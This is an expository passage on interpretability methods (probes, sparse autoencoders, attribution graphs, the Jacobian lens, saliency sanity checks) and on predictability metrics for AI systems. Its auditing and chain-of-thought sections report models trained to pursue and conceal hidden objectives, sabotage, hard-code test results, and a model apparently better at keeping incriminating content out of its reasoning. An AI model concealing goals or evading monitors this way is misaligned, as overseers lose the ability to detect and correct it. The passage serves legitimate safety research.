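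A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a chosen property from this activity. To look for verb tense, a researcher collects sentences labelled past or present, records the activity h at one layer, and fits

P(past) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

with adjustable weights w and a constant b. If the probe predicts well on new sentences, information about tense is present in that layer in an easily readable form. A probe is cheap, but it needs access to the model's internals and labelled examples, and it finds only the property that the researcher thought of. It also can't show that the model uses the information, as the experiment on the pathology network UNI illustrates. To test for use, researchers have to change the activity, for instance by removing the part that lies along w, and see whether the output changes.

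Sparse autoencoders don't require a list of properties in advance. They are networks trained without labels to break a model's internal activity into many features, of which only a few are active at once. An encoder turns the activity h into feature strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, none of them negative. A decoder then rebuilds the activity by adding up one fixed direction dᵢ for each feature:

ĥ = c + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

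where c is a constant. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activity. The second, the sparsity penalty, adds to the loss for each active feature. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse. Developers also fix the length of the directions dᵢ, since otherwise training could lower the penalty by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction.

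The penalty affects which features the autoencoder learns. Suppose the activity is (2,2) and the available directions are (1,0), (0,1) and the diagonal (0.71,0.71). The first two can rebuild the activity together with strengths of 2 and 2, for a penalty of 4λ. The diagonal can rebuild it alone with a strength of 2.83, for a penalty of 2.83λ, so the penalty favors the diagonal. If the two numbers usually occurred separately in the data, the first two directions would have a lower penalty. Assuming sparsity narrows down the possible answers, just as other assumptions let independent component analysis separate voices, but the assumption has to be true of the model for those answers to be right.

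The features come without names. To name one, researchers gather the passages where it is most active and look for what they have in common, or have another language model write a description. They can then check how well the description predicts the feature's activity in other passages. The description can still be wrong, especially for passages where the feature is only weakly active.

An autoencoder can reveal features that no researcher would have thought to probe for. However, it takes a lot of compute to train, and its list of features omits anything it fails to reconstruct. It is also unsupervised, so a low loss doesn't show that its features correspond to meaningful parts of the model's computation.

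### Tracing a computation through features

Researchers build an attribution graph to see how one active feature led to another, which a list of active features doesn't show. The graph is a diagram of the influences among features for one prompt.

In a common version, they train sparse features to reproduce what a layer computes from its input, so that the features can stand in for part of the calculation. They run the prompt and hold the attention pattern fixed, which means recording how much each position drew on earlier tokens and treating those amounts as constants. With a few other quantities fixed in the same way, the influence of one feature on a later one is a simple product:

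influence = strength of the earlier feature × weight of the connection

For example, suppose a later feature receives input from one feature of strength 4 with weight 1.5 and another of strength 2 with weight −0.5. Their influences are 6 and −1, for a total of 5. The researchers work backwards from the answer in this way, remove the weak connections and group features with similar meanings. They then test the diagram by switching off a feature in the original model and checking whether the answer changes as predicted.

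Such a graph can show which earlier features led to an answer, which neither a probe nor a list of features can do. It requires full access to the model, trained features for many layers and much human interpretation. Each graph describes a single prompt, and a slightly different question may produce a different graph. Because the attention pattern is held fixed, the graph also doesn't explain why the model attended to those tokens.

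### Reading out the words a model is disposed to produce

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026), published by the AI company Anthropic, describes a method called the Jacobian lens. The method looks for internal activity that makes a model more likely to produce a particular word, now or later in the text, and it needs no trained features.

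A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output of a calculation changes when someone slightly changes each input. Here the inputs are the numbers at a middle layer, and the outputs are the numbers at the final layer, for the same token and all later ones. The researchers averaged these tables over positions in 1,000 prompts to get one matrix Jₗ for each layer l. For the activity hₗ at that layer, the readout is

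softmax(U · norm(Jₗhₗ))

where norm rescales the numbers, U is the model's own matrix for turning final activity into a score for every token, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. The tokens at the top of the list are the ones that such activity tends to promote across many contexts. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out Jₗ and treats the middle layer as if it were the final one. It gives similar results in the last few layers and less readable ones earlier.

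One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the readout at middle layers, though it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether it affected the answer, the researchers measured how much of the activity lay along the directions for "spider" and "ant", swapped the two amounts and left the rest unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts with an unstated intermediate step, the same kind of swap produced the predicted answer in 70% of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

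Another experiment shows why a successful probe is weak evidence that the model uses what the probe detects. For 90 such prompts, the researchers built probes for the intermediate concept by averaging the model's activity over prompts that implied it. They split each probe into a part made of lens directions, which typically explained 10% to 15% of its variance, and the remainder. Swapping the lens part changed the answer as predicted on 61% of prompts, while swapping the remainder did so on 28%. The 28% fell to 6% when they prevented the change from spreading into the lens directions at later layers. Most of what these probes picked up therefore had little effect of its own on the answer.

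The model also doesn't always use a word that appears in the readout. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the readout whether the model had to name the language or just continue the text. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French", the model named the wrong language but still continued the text in fluent Spanish.

Information can also affect behaviour without appearing in the readout. The model broke lines of text at about the right width, which requires some record of their length, but no numbers appeared in the readout until a question required the count. Gurnee and colleagues compare the words in the readout to the contents of a "global workspace", a term from a theory of human consciousness, but take no position on whether the model has experiences. The method covers only part of what the model computes, and the lens directions never explained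 more than 10% of the variance in the model's activity.

The lens has other limits. It can show only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. A readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related. In roughly the first third of the layers, the output is mostly noise, and the researchers can't interpret some readouts from later layers.

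They also compare the lens with methods that describe internal activity in whole sentences, including the natural language autoencoders discussed above. These methods can express relations and longer concepts, but they take more computation to run and can produce descriptions that have no basis in the activity. The lens needs one matrix per layer, which users calculate once and can then apply to any text. Users need the model's weights, so outsiders can't apply the lens to Claude. However, *J-Space*, a blog post from the AI model hosting company Hugging Face, tries to reproduce a small example on an open model.

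Gurnee and colleagues found the same kind of structure in a base model, so it doesn't come only from later training on human feedback. Because the lens takes little compute, they suggest using it to flag transcripts for human review, but they don't claim that this monitoring is enough to catch harmful behaviour. If training had made such behaviour as routine as inserting line breaks, it might never appear in the lens's readout.

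## Whether an explanation can be relied on

A heat map or a list of features can look sensible even if it has little to do with what the model computes. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes two qualities that people often confuse. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing.

Suppose a classifier diagnoses COVID-19 from the stamp in the corner of an X-ray. A heat map that highlights the stamp would faithfully show what the classifier used, though a doctor might dismiss it as a software fault. A map that highlights the lungs would be unfaithful but would convince many doctors. It is more dangerous because it hides the problem from the people most likely to notice it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can persuade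 people whether or not the model's prediction is correct.

The Clever Hans results for the factory detectors depend on the heat maps being faithful. An unfaithful map could miss the contamination on a bottle even if the detector responded to it, so the map would not reveal a fault in the detector. The resizing experiment gave separate evidence that the maps were right for the pixel-distance detector.

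### Deleting what an explanation highlights

If a region contributed to an output, removing it should usually change the output. In the earlier distance detector example, the new item (3,1) had a score of 10, and the attribution assigned 9 of this to the first feature. Replacing the 3 with the stored item's 0 lowers the score by exactly 9, to 1.

Other models are harder to test this way. Suppose a classifier's score is the larger of two numbers, 5 from the stamp and 5 from the lungs. Deleting either region leaves the score at 5, so a researcher who deletes one region at a time would conclude that neither matters. Deletion can also create a picture unlike anything in the training data. If someone covers part of a bottle with a grey square, the anomaly score may rise because the square itself is unusual.

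Hooker and colleagues proposed a variant in 2018, called "remove and retrain", that avoids this second problem. As *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) explains, researchers delete the highlighted pixels from the training images and train a new classifier on what remains. If the pixels were important, accuracy should drop sharply. But the method needs labels, and the new classifier may learn a cue that the old one ignored. If researchers delete every stamp, for example, it may use the lungs instead and do just as well, even though the original explanation was right.

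Researchers can also test an explanation method on a task where they already know the correct explanation. They might train a classifier on scans in which only the stamp separates the two classes, then check whether the explanation highlights the stamp. Such a task is artificially simple, so a method that passes may still fail on a network that uses many overlapping cues.

### Randomising the weights

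*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether explanations depend on the model at all. Saliency maps are heat maps of the pixels that influence an image classifier's output. The researchers replaced the classifier's trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change.

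The two methods that passed were the plain gradient, which records how much the output changes when each pixel changes slightly, and GradCAM, which uses the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back to the pixels, produced almost the same map however many layers the researchers randomised. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any training.

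In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than guessing on new pictures. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten zero, and an observer could have mistaken this for a good explanation.

Some maps changed numerically but still looked convincing. One common method multiplies each pixel's brightness by its gradient. In a linear model with weights of 0.3 and 0.9, two pixels with brightnesses of 10 and 0 produce the map (3, 0). With random weights of −0.5 and 0.2, the map becomes (−5, 0). The sign has changed, but both maps mark the first pixel and leave the second blank because its brightness is zero. In the experiments, the outline of a bird likewise remained visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers.

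This result is relevant to LRP, the attribution method described earlier. Adebayo and colleagues cite work showing that a basic version of LRP gives the same output as brightness times gradient in rectifier networks without constant terms. Versions of LRP that weight positive contributions more heavily need their own tests.

The weight test has since become a routine check. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls it a necessary condition for any explanation method, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a newer kind of image network. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) notes that numerical measures of similarity sometimes disagreed with what people saw in the maps, so the result can depend on the measure. Passing is also weak evidence that a method explains anything, because a program that used the weights only to seed a random pattern would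 pass too.

### Sparse autoencoders with different seeds

Sparse autoencoders are also hard to check because they are themselves unsupervised learners. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare their output with, and different sets of features may reconstruct the model's activity about equally well.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much the learned features depend on the random seed. They trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Each had about 32,000 features. The researchers then paired the features of one with those of the other to maximize the average similarity.

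The measure of similarity was the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both the encoder and decoder comparisons, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of the features were shared. For autoencoders with about 131,000 features on the larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

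Comparing more training runs increased the share of matched features only slowly. Among nine autoencoders for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in any one had no match in the other eight. Some of these unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.87 out of 1. The most similar feature in another run responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. On average, though, features that appeared in more runs had better descriptions.

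Stability also depends on the type of autoencoder. The low figures come from autoencoders that keep a fixed number of the strongest features for each token. Earlier studies of GPT-2 used smaller autoencoders with a sparsity penalty like the one described in the previous section, and found that more than 90% of features were shared. Paulo and Belrose confirmed that this older type is more stable. They also found that overlap rose with longer training and fell as the number of features grew. As with clusters, stability doesn't show that the features are right.

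They attribute the disagreement to the many local optima of the training loss. Similarly, different starting centres led k-means to group the four corners of the rectangle differently. Even a perfect search for the lowest loss would leave some questions open. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two features always occur together, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions. For example, if thunder and lightning were always mentioned together, one combined feature would reconstruct the activity as well as two separate ones.

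Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder is a useful way to divide up a model's activity, but that nobody should treat its features as a complete list of those the model uses. One response has been to look for more stable designs, such as the "archetypal" autoencoder for image models that Fel and colleagues proposed in 2025, which *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites. The same paper cites Peng and colleagues, who in 2025 recommended autoencoders for discovering unknown concepts rather than for acting on known ones. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cautions that good functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible features.

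Peng and colleagues' advice fits the evidence. A feature that someone finds and confirms by experiment is still a discovery, even if another run would have missed it. Failing to find a feature is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it. Suppose a feature for some harmful behaviour appears in 40% of training runs. One autoencoder has a 60% chance of missing it, and five independent ones have about an 8% chance of all missing it (0.6⁵). An investigator doesn't know how often a feature appears across runs, and for some features the rate may be far lower than 40%.

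### Sparse autoencoders on untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the weight test on sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia models with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters and made several randomised copies of each. In some copies, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They also used the models as they were before training. They then trained an autoencoder on each layer they studied, using 100 million tokens of text.

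The researchers sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and had another language model describe them. They scored each feature by how well its description predicted which tokens in new passages activated it. In many settings, trained and randomised models had similar scores. Scores fell to nearly chance only for a control in which each token received new random numbers each time it occurred.

A random network can produce features that are easy to describe because language already has the necessary structure. Even a random network turns each occurrence of a rare word such as "serendipitous" into similar activity. An autoencoder can find that activity, and the description "the word serendipitous" will be accurate. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that such descriptions may be faithful accounts of the little that a random network does. But a high average score can't show that the features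 reflect anything the model learned.

Another measure did distinguish the trained models from the randomised ones. Features in later layers of trained models tended to respond to many different tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while those in randomised models mostly still responded to one token or a few.

Other studies had found clearer differences. Bricken and colleagues (2023) could tell trained networks from random ones by their scores, but those networks had only one layer. Heap and colleagues also found a larger gap in their smallest models than in their largest. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Unlike many word meanings, useful chess concepts such as a knight fork don't correspond to single rare symbols. Researchers can therefore learn something from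 these scores if they also report the score for a randomised network.

### Searching for an aim that someone planted

Experimenters can plant a known answer on a larger scale by training an aim into a language model, then ask investigators to find it. The experimenters designed the aim but the investigators do not know it, so these experiments come closest to testing whether inspection can uncover behaviour an auditor did not expect.

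In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) invented 52 flaws that reward models supposedly have, such as a preference for answers that recommend films. A reward model is a program that scores a language model's answers during later training, in place of a human judge. They trained a language model on documents describing the flaws, then trained it further to exploit them and to conceal that it was doing so. Four human teams then investigated the model, and three of them found that it aimed to exploit the flaws.

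Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B. They left some of the flaws out of the later training, and their model exploited those too, which suggests it had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits. It almost never admitted the aim when questioned. *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that outsiders can't recognise the flaws from the model's answers alone, because the flaws are invented.

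The researchers found a clue using a sparse autoencoder. One feature was active where the model added a needless decimal or recommended a film, and also on the training documents that described these flaws. In the original Llama model, however, the same feature was active mainly on chemistry and other technical subjects. The researchers found it by looking at the 20 most active features on prompts from the data used to train the aim into the model. They say they don't know whether it would have helped a team that didn't already know the answer.

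Human teams can play such a game only once, so Anthropic built agents to automate the investigation. According to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, a single agent found the aim in Marks and colleagues' model 13% of the time. Agents tended to fixate on their first hypothesis, but running many in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were key to the agents' success. Anthropic had also developed the agent on this same model, so success rates may be lower on other models.

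Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) extended the method to 56 models in *AuditBench*. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and planted each in four ways. They trained half of the models on example conversations that showed the behaviour, and the other half on 40,000 documents describing invented tests in which someone had observed it. Learning to predict these documents made the models behave as described, so training on unlabelled text can plant a behaviour without demonstrations.

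The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It had 16 attempts at each target with each set of tools, and an attempt counted as a success if any of its ten final guesses was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which had a second model write varied texts for the target to continue, raised the rate to 58.0%. Tools that read the target's internal activity helped mainly with the easiest group of targets, where they averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat. On harder groups, they often lowered the success rate.

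Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, with some exceptions. One model was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. Using chat alone, the agent found this in 1 of 16 attempts. Adding the autoencoder raised this to 8, because features related to AI governance suggested what to ask about, but three other tools succeeded in 14 or 15 attempts. Another model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The autoencoder found a feature for competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. A faithful clue therefore helps only if the investigator can turn it into the right hypothesis, and a more capable agent might have done better.

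*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the investigator had to recognise harmless models as well as saboteurs. A researcher at Anthropic received five versions of Claude, three of them trained to sabotage the company's work. An automated agent had produced about 2,100 test transcripts. The researcher classified all five versions correctly within the two hours allowed. The agent's summary and average scores alone revealed only one saboteur, because they obscured the few damning transcripts among thousands of others. The researcher found the other two by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. The models hadn't been trained to hide the sabotage, so the result doesn't show how well the audit would work if they had been.

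### Aims that nobody planted

Success in these games shows that a method can find behaviour of the kind that the experimenters planted. An auditor of a real model wants to know how much a failed search should reassure her. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has a harmful aim, and that her method would find such an aim 42% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If she finds nothing, the chance falls to

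0.10 × 0.58 / (0.10 × 0.58 + 0.90) ≈ 6%

If the method finds natural aims only 10% of the time, the chance falls only to about 9%. The 42% figure comes from the games and applies to one planted aim. No one has a comparable figure for natural aims, because measuring one would require a record of which models have them.

Natural aims may be harder to find than those in Sheshadri and colleagues' AuditBench models, which received narrow extra training that changes a small and fairly readable part of a network. A tendency that developed throughout pretraining may be more diffuse. The agent also knew there was something to find, and someone had been able to describe it in a sentence. An unexpected learned outcome may not match any description an investigator would think to test.

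Natural aims could also be easier to find in one respect, because the experimenters trained many of their models not to admit the planted behaviour. How large a part concealment plays in natural cases is unknown. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on many kinds of model because nobody knows which kind future systems will most resemble. In their benchmark, average success across tools ranged from 51.3% on the easiest group of models to 22.2% on the hardest, even though the groups had the same planted behaviours.

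Investigators sometimes find things that nobody planted. Anthropic reports that one of its agents found several behaviours later described in the documentation for Claude 4, including one it calls the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that their agent may discover real faults in the underlying Llama model, which the benchmark would mark as wrong because they aren't the planted answer. Such discoveries don't show how much the tools miss.

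### A model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, is much easier to read than a list of internal features. But pretraining rewards text that resembles what people write, and people's explanations describe their own reasons, so a model can learn to write a convincing explanation without learning to describe its own computation. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* makes the same point about programs trained on human-written explanations, whose output is plausible but not guaranteed to be faithful.

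*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that research on language models' self-explanations has focused on how plausible they are, and that researchers have no agreed measure of faithfulness. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found a positive correlation between the two qualities, but warned that its sample was small. In *LExT* (2025), a comparison on medical questions, the general-purpose models Llama and Gemma scored well on both. BioMistral, a medical model, gave highly plausible explanations but scored poorly on faithfulness.

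Written reasoning can be useful to a monitor without being fully faithful. If a model writes that it will delete a file it has no permission to delete, a monitor can stop it even if the stated motive is wrong. AI companies therefore measure "monitorability". *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes OpenAI's definition of this as the extent to which the reasoning contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports that in 2025 several OpenAI researchers co-signed a paper that called such monitoring valuable but "fragile".

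On 3 September 2026, OpenAI reported that monitorability had fallen in its new model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in that reasoning. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that the decrease is described as "substantial" in the model's documentation.

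OpenAI says the findings come largely from tests in which evaluators told the model to avoid detection. It also found that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall, and saw no sign of hidden messages within ordinary-looking reasoning. The results therefore don't show that Astra conceals misconduct in normal use, but they do make clean-looking reasoning weaker evidence of good conduct, because a model that can leave out incriminating information could produce the same text whether or not it had misbehaved. OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques that go beyond reading the chain of thought.

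Design changes could further reduce the value of written reasoning. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) reports that experts were alarmed by OpenAI's use of "looped" networks, which pass their activity through the same layers repeatedly. The experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until models reason in steps that people can't read at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

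## What predictability means and how it is measured

People can sometimes predict whether a system will work even when they can't reliably explain how it works. For example, passengers in a self-driving car about to cross a mountain pass in fog want to know whether it will get them across safely. Records of earlier journeys might be enough to predict this, even if nobody can interpret the car's neural network.

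A system's predictability is how accurately a specified kind of predictor can forecast the validity of its outcomes, meaning how good they are by a specified measure such as correctness or safety. Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues developed this definition in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

The predictor only has to forecast whether an output will be valid, not what the output will be. A company that asks a language model for a marketing speech hopes for wording it couldn't have predicted, but wants to know in advance whether the speech will offend anyone. Similarly, astronomers who cluster stars could try to forecast how often independent evidence will confirm a group, without knowing which groups they will find.

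### The formula

For a single system that keeps no memory of earlier requests, the unpredictability is

Q = min over p̂ ∈ F_b of E[ S( p̂(V | i, s, u), v ) ]

Here i is an instance, such as one journey, s is the system and u is the user. The observed validity v is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The predictor p̂ uses information about i, s and u to assign a probability to each possible value of the validity V. F_b is the family of predictors under consideration, and b is their budget, which limits things like computing power, training data or the number of input features. S is a penalty for the gap between the forecast and the result. E averages the penalty over the situations in which people use the system and over any randomness in the results. The minimum selects the best predictor in the family, so Q is 0 if that predictor is always right.

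For outcomes that either succeed or fail, a common penalty is the Brier score:

S = (p̂ − v)²

where p̂ now stands for the forecast probability of success. A forecast of 80% costs 0.04 if the system succeeds and 0.64 if it fails. If the true chance of success is q and the forecast is r, the expected score is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right is zero when r equals q, so a forecaster does best by stating the true chance. The second term remains however good the forecaster is. For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the second term is 0.21. Someone who knows nothing can score 0.25 by always saying 50%.

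### Two cars with the same success rate

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* illustrates the definition with six imaginary driving systems. All of them succeed on 62.5% of journeys, but their failures depend in different ways on fog and bends in the road. A simpler example with two cars shows how systems with the same success rate can differ in predictability. One car succeeds on every straight road and fails on every winding one, and 62.5% of its journeys are on straight roads. The other fails at random on 37.5% of its journeys, whatever the road.

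A predictor that knows the road can forecast the straight-road car perfectly, for a Brier score of 0. For the erratic car, it can't do better than forecast 62.5% every time, which gives

0.625 × 0.375 ≈ 0.234

The score of 0 depends on the information the predictor has. If it has data only on fog, and fog is equally common on both kinds of road, its best score for the straight-road car is also 0.234, even though the car has not changed. A predictability score therefore means little without a description of the predictors.

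Researchers can't try every predictor in a large family, so they train one and test it on new cases. A low Brier score shows that someone can forecast the system on similar cases. A high score is weaker evidence that nobody can forecast it, because the researchers may have left out the feature that matters. For example, a car that fails whenever the sun is low might seem erratic if the predictor doesn't take the sun's position into account.

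The validity envelope is the set of conditions under which a predictor forecasts, with small error, that a system will work well enough. Formally, it is the largest set of situations in which the average validity is at least ω and the average forecasting error is at most σ. With ω = 1 and σ = 0.01, the straight-road car's envelope consists of all the straight roads, and a company could sell the car for use on those roads only. The erratic car's envelope is empty, because no choice of road or weather raises its success rate above 62.5%. (Operating limits in safety certification, which the next section covers, are a related idea.)

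Because the formal definition uses averages, an envelope can include journeys where the car is certain to fail. With ω = 0.95, the straight-road car's envelope could cover 65.8% of its journeys (62.5/0.95), including some of these failures on winding roads. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* also describes a safer rule, which sets a minimum forecast for each journey separately.

It also reports a real application from 2022, in which researchers used four versions of the language model GPT-3 to reformat data. They trained a small predictor on features of the requests and the models, then rejected any request whose predicted chance of success was below 1%. This avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers, raising the share of correct answers from 55.2% overall to 69.2% among those that remained.

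An envelope's reliability depends on the data used to build it. If all the recorded journeys took place in summer, they can't show whether straight roads are still safe under snow.

### Why validity belongs beside predictability

A car that crashes on every journey is perfectly predictable. If a crash is coded as 0, the forecast and the result are always 0, so the Brier score is 0, the same as for a car that never crashes. Anyone who reports a system's predictability therefore has to report its validity too.

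A more successful system is sometimes harder to predict. In the AnimalAI Olympics, a competition in which programs navigate a virtual arena to find rewards, an entrant called Sparklemotion succeeded more often than one called Juohmaru but was much harder to predict. A user who can decline the tasks that a program will probably fail might prefer Juohmaru, but Sparklemotion is the better choice if failures do no harm.

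In the same competition, a few features improved the forecasts. Forecasts based on the overall success rate of all the entrants had a Brier score of 0.248, and using each entrant's own success rate lowered it to 0.176. Adding three facts about the task, such as the size of the reward and its distance, lowered it further to 0.154.

Brier scores can mislead when people compare systems with different success rates. If a car fails at random on 1% of journeys, the best possible score is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. That score looks excellent, even though nobody can tell which journeys will fail. A fairer test compares the predictor with a baseline that always predicts the success rate q and so scores q(1 − q). The largest version of GPT-3 succeeded on 68.9% of the reformatting tasks, which gives a baseline of about 0.214. The trained predictor improved on this with a score of 0.125.

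Researchers also use AUROC, here the probability that a random success gets a higher forecast than a random failure, with 0.5 again meaning chance. AUROC doesn't depend on how often the system succeeds, but it measures only the order of the forecasts, so a predictor that assigns 2% to every failure and 3% to every success gets a perfect score. Researchers therefore also check calibration, which is whether the system succeeds about 70% of the time when the forecast is 70%, for example.

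### Determinism, reliability and explainability

A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input. If any computer program may serve as a predictor and the results involve no chance, some predictor has a Q of 0, but finding it may be hopeless. For example, a frozen neural network can be fully deterministic and still fail on pictures that have nothing obvious in common. A system can also be random and still predictable. A chat assistant that picks its words partly by chance may phrase an answer differently each time but always answer correctly.

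Reliability concerns how often a system fails. In *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues*, Doyle, Tucci and colleagues (2022) compiled definitions of terms that an international panel of experts raised in connection with trust in autonomous systems. They distinguish predictability from reliability because a system can fail predictably. Suppose two cars fail equally often, but one of them fails only on winding roads. The cars are equally unreliable, but passengers in that one can avoid its failures by staying off winding roads.

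Explainability and predictability can occur in any combination:

| | Predictable | Unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| **Explainable** | A pixel-distance detector that misses faint scratches | A classifier that calls every X-ray healthy |
| **Not explainable** | AlphaGo against a beginner | An opaque network whose errors follow no known pattern |

An engineer can see from the detector's formula that faint differences add little to the score. This explains why the detector missed the scratches and lets her predict that it will miss more. AlphaGo's networks are far harder to explain, but anyone would predict that AlphaGo will beat a beginner.

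The X-ray classifier adapts a case from *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*. It always answers "healthy", so it is easy to explain and its output is perfectly predictable. But it is wrong exactly when the patient is ill, so predicting its mistakes is as hard as diagnosing the patients. If half of them are ill, a predictor that can't read X-rays will get a Brier score of 0.25, the same as always giving a 50% chance of error. A simple model can therefore still be hard to predict in the sense that matters to a patient, which is whether its answer is correct.

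Explanations can still improve forecasts, especially for untested conditions. An engineer who knew that a factory detector relied on fine detail could have forecast that a new resizing routine would hide defects. A predictor trained on the detector's past results would have missed this. Similarly, a predictor trained on scans in which a stamp always accompanies the disease will forecast success for a classifier that relies on the stamp. That forecast will be wrong as soon as a hospital changes its stamps.

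### Forecasting which questions a language model gets right

A forecast about a language model can come from a person, from the model itself or from a separate predictor. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* cites work from 2024 which found that models make more errors on questions that people rate as harder, but that people in practice failed to use difficulty to spot the wrong answers.

Models can also estimate their own chances of success. In the GPT-3 experiment, the models' own confidence predicted success slightly better than the separate predictor did, but it was available only after running them. Language models' calibration had been improving, but OpenAI reported in 2023 that fine-tuning on human preferences made it considerably worse. Models can instead be asked in advance how good they are at a kind of task, but *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*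 (2025) found such self-ratings comparatively unreliable.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues built separate predictors for 15 language models in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025; revised version published under the same title in *Nature*, 2026). They wrote 18 rubrics, each of which rates how much a question demands of one thing, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science, on a scale from 0 to 5 or more. A question about what someone falsely believes might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning.

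The language model GPT-4o used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 published benchmarks. On a sample of the questions, its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people. All 15 models then answered the questions, and the researchers trained a predictor of each model's success. Each predictor's only inputs were the 18 ratings and a figure for how easily someone could guess the answer. For comparison, the researchers also trained a predictor on a standard numerical summary of the words in each question, and fine-tuned the language model LLaMA to forecast success from the full text.

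The table gives the AUROC averaged over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones. The calibration error, in brackets, is the typical gap between the forecast probability and the actual success rate.

| Predictor | Known tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.839 (0.011) | 0.810 (0.022) | 0.747 (0.037) |
| Summary of words | 0.805 (0.032) | 0.740 (0.047) | 0.480 (0.114) |
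| Fine-tuned LLaMA | 0.840 (0.043) | 0.788 (0.075) | 0.692 (0.121) |

On known tasks, the ratings-based predictor had about the same AUROC as the fine-tuned model and was better calibrated, although it took four seconds to train instead of 300 hours. It had the highest AUROC on unfamiliar material, while the word-based predictor fell to slightly worse than guessing on new benchmarks. A plausible reason is that particular words are good clues only within one benchmark, while demands such as logical reasoning occur in many.

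The ratings also allow a simple kind of explanation. Zhou and colleagues define a model's ability on a scale as the level at which it gets half the questions right. One small DeepSeek model had an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. It correctly answered 90.5% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with typical demand levels of 2 and 1 on those scales. On a set of olympiad problems with demands of about 4 and 5, it answered 13.3% correctly. Comparing a question's demands with the model's record explains a failure in this way, but doesn't identify the calculation inside the network that went wrong. It therefore complements methods for inspecting networks but can't replace them.

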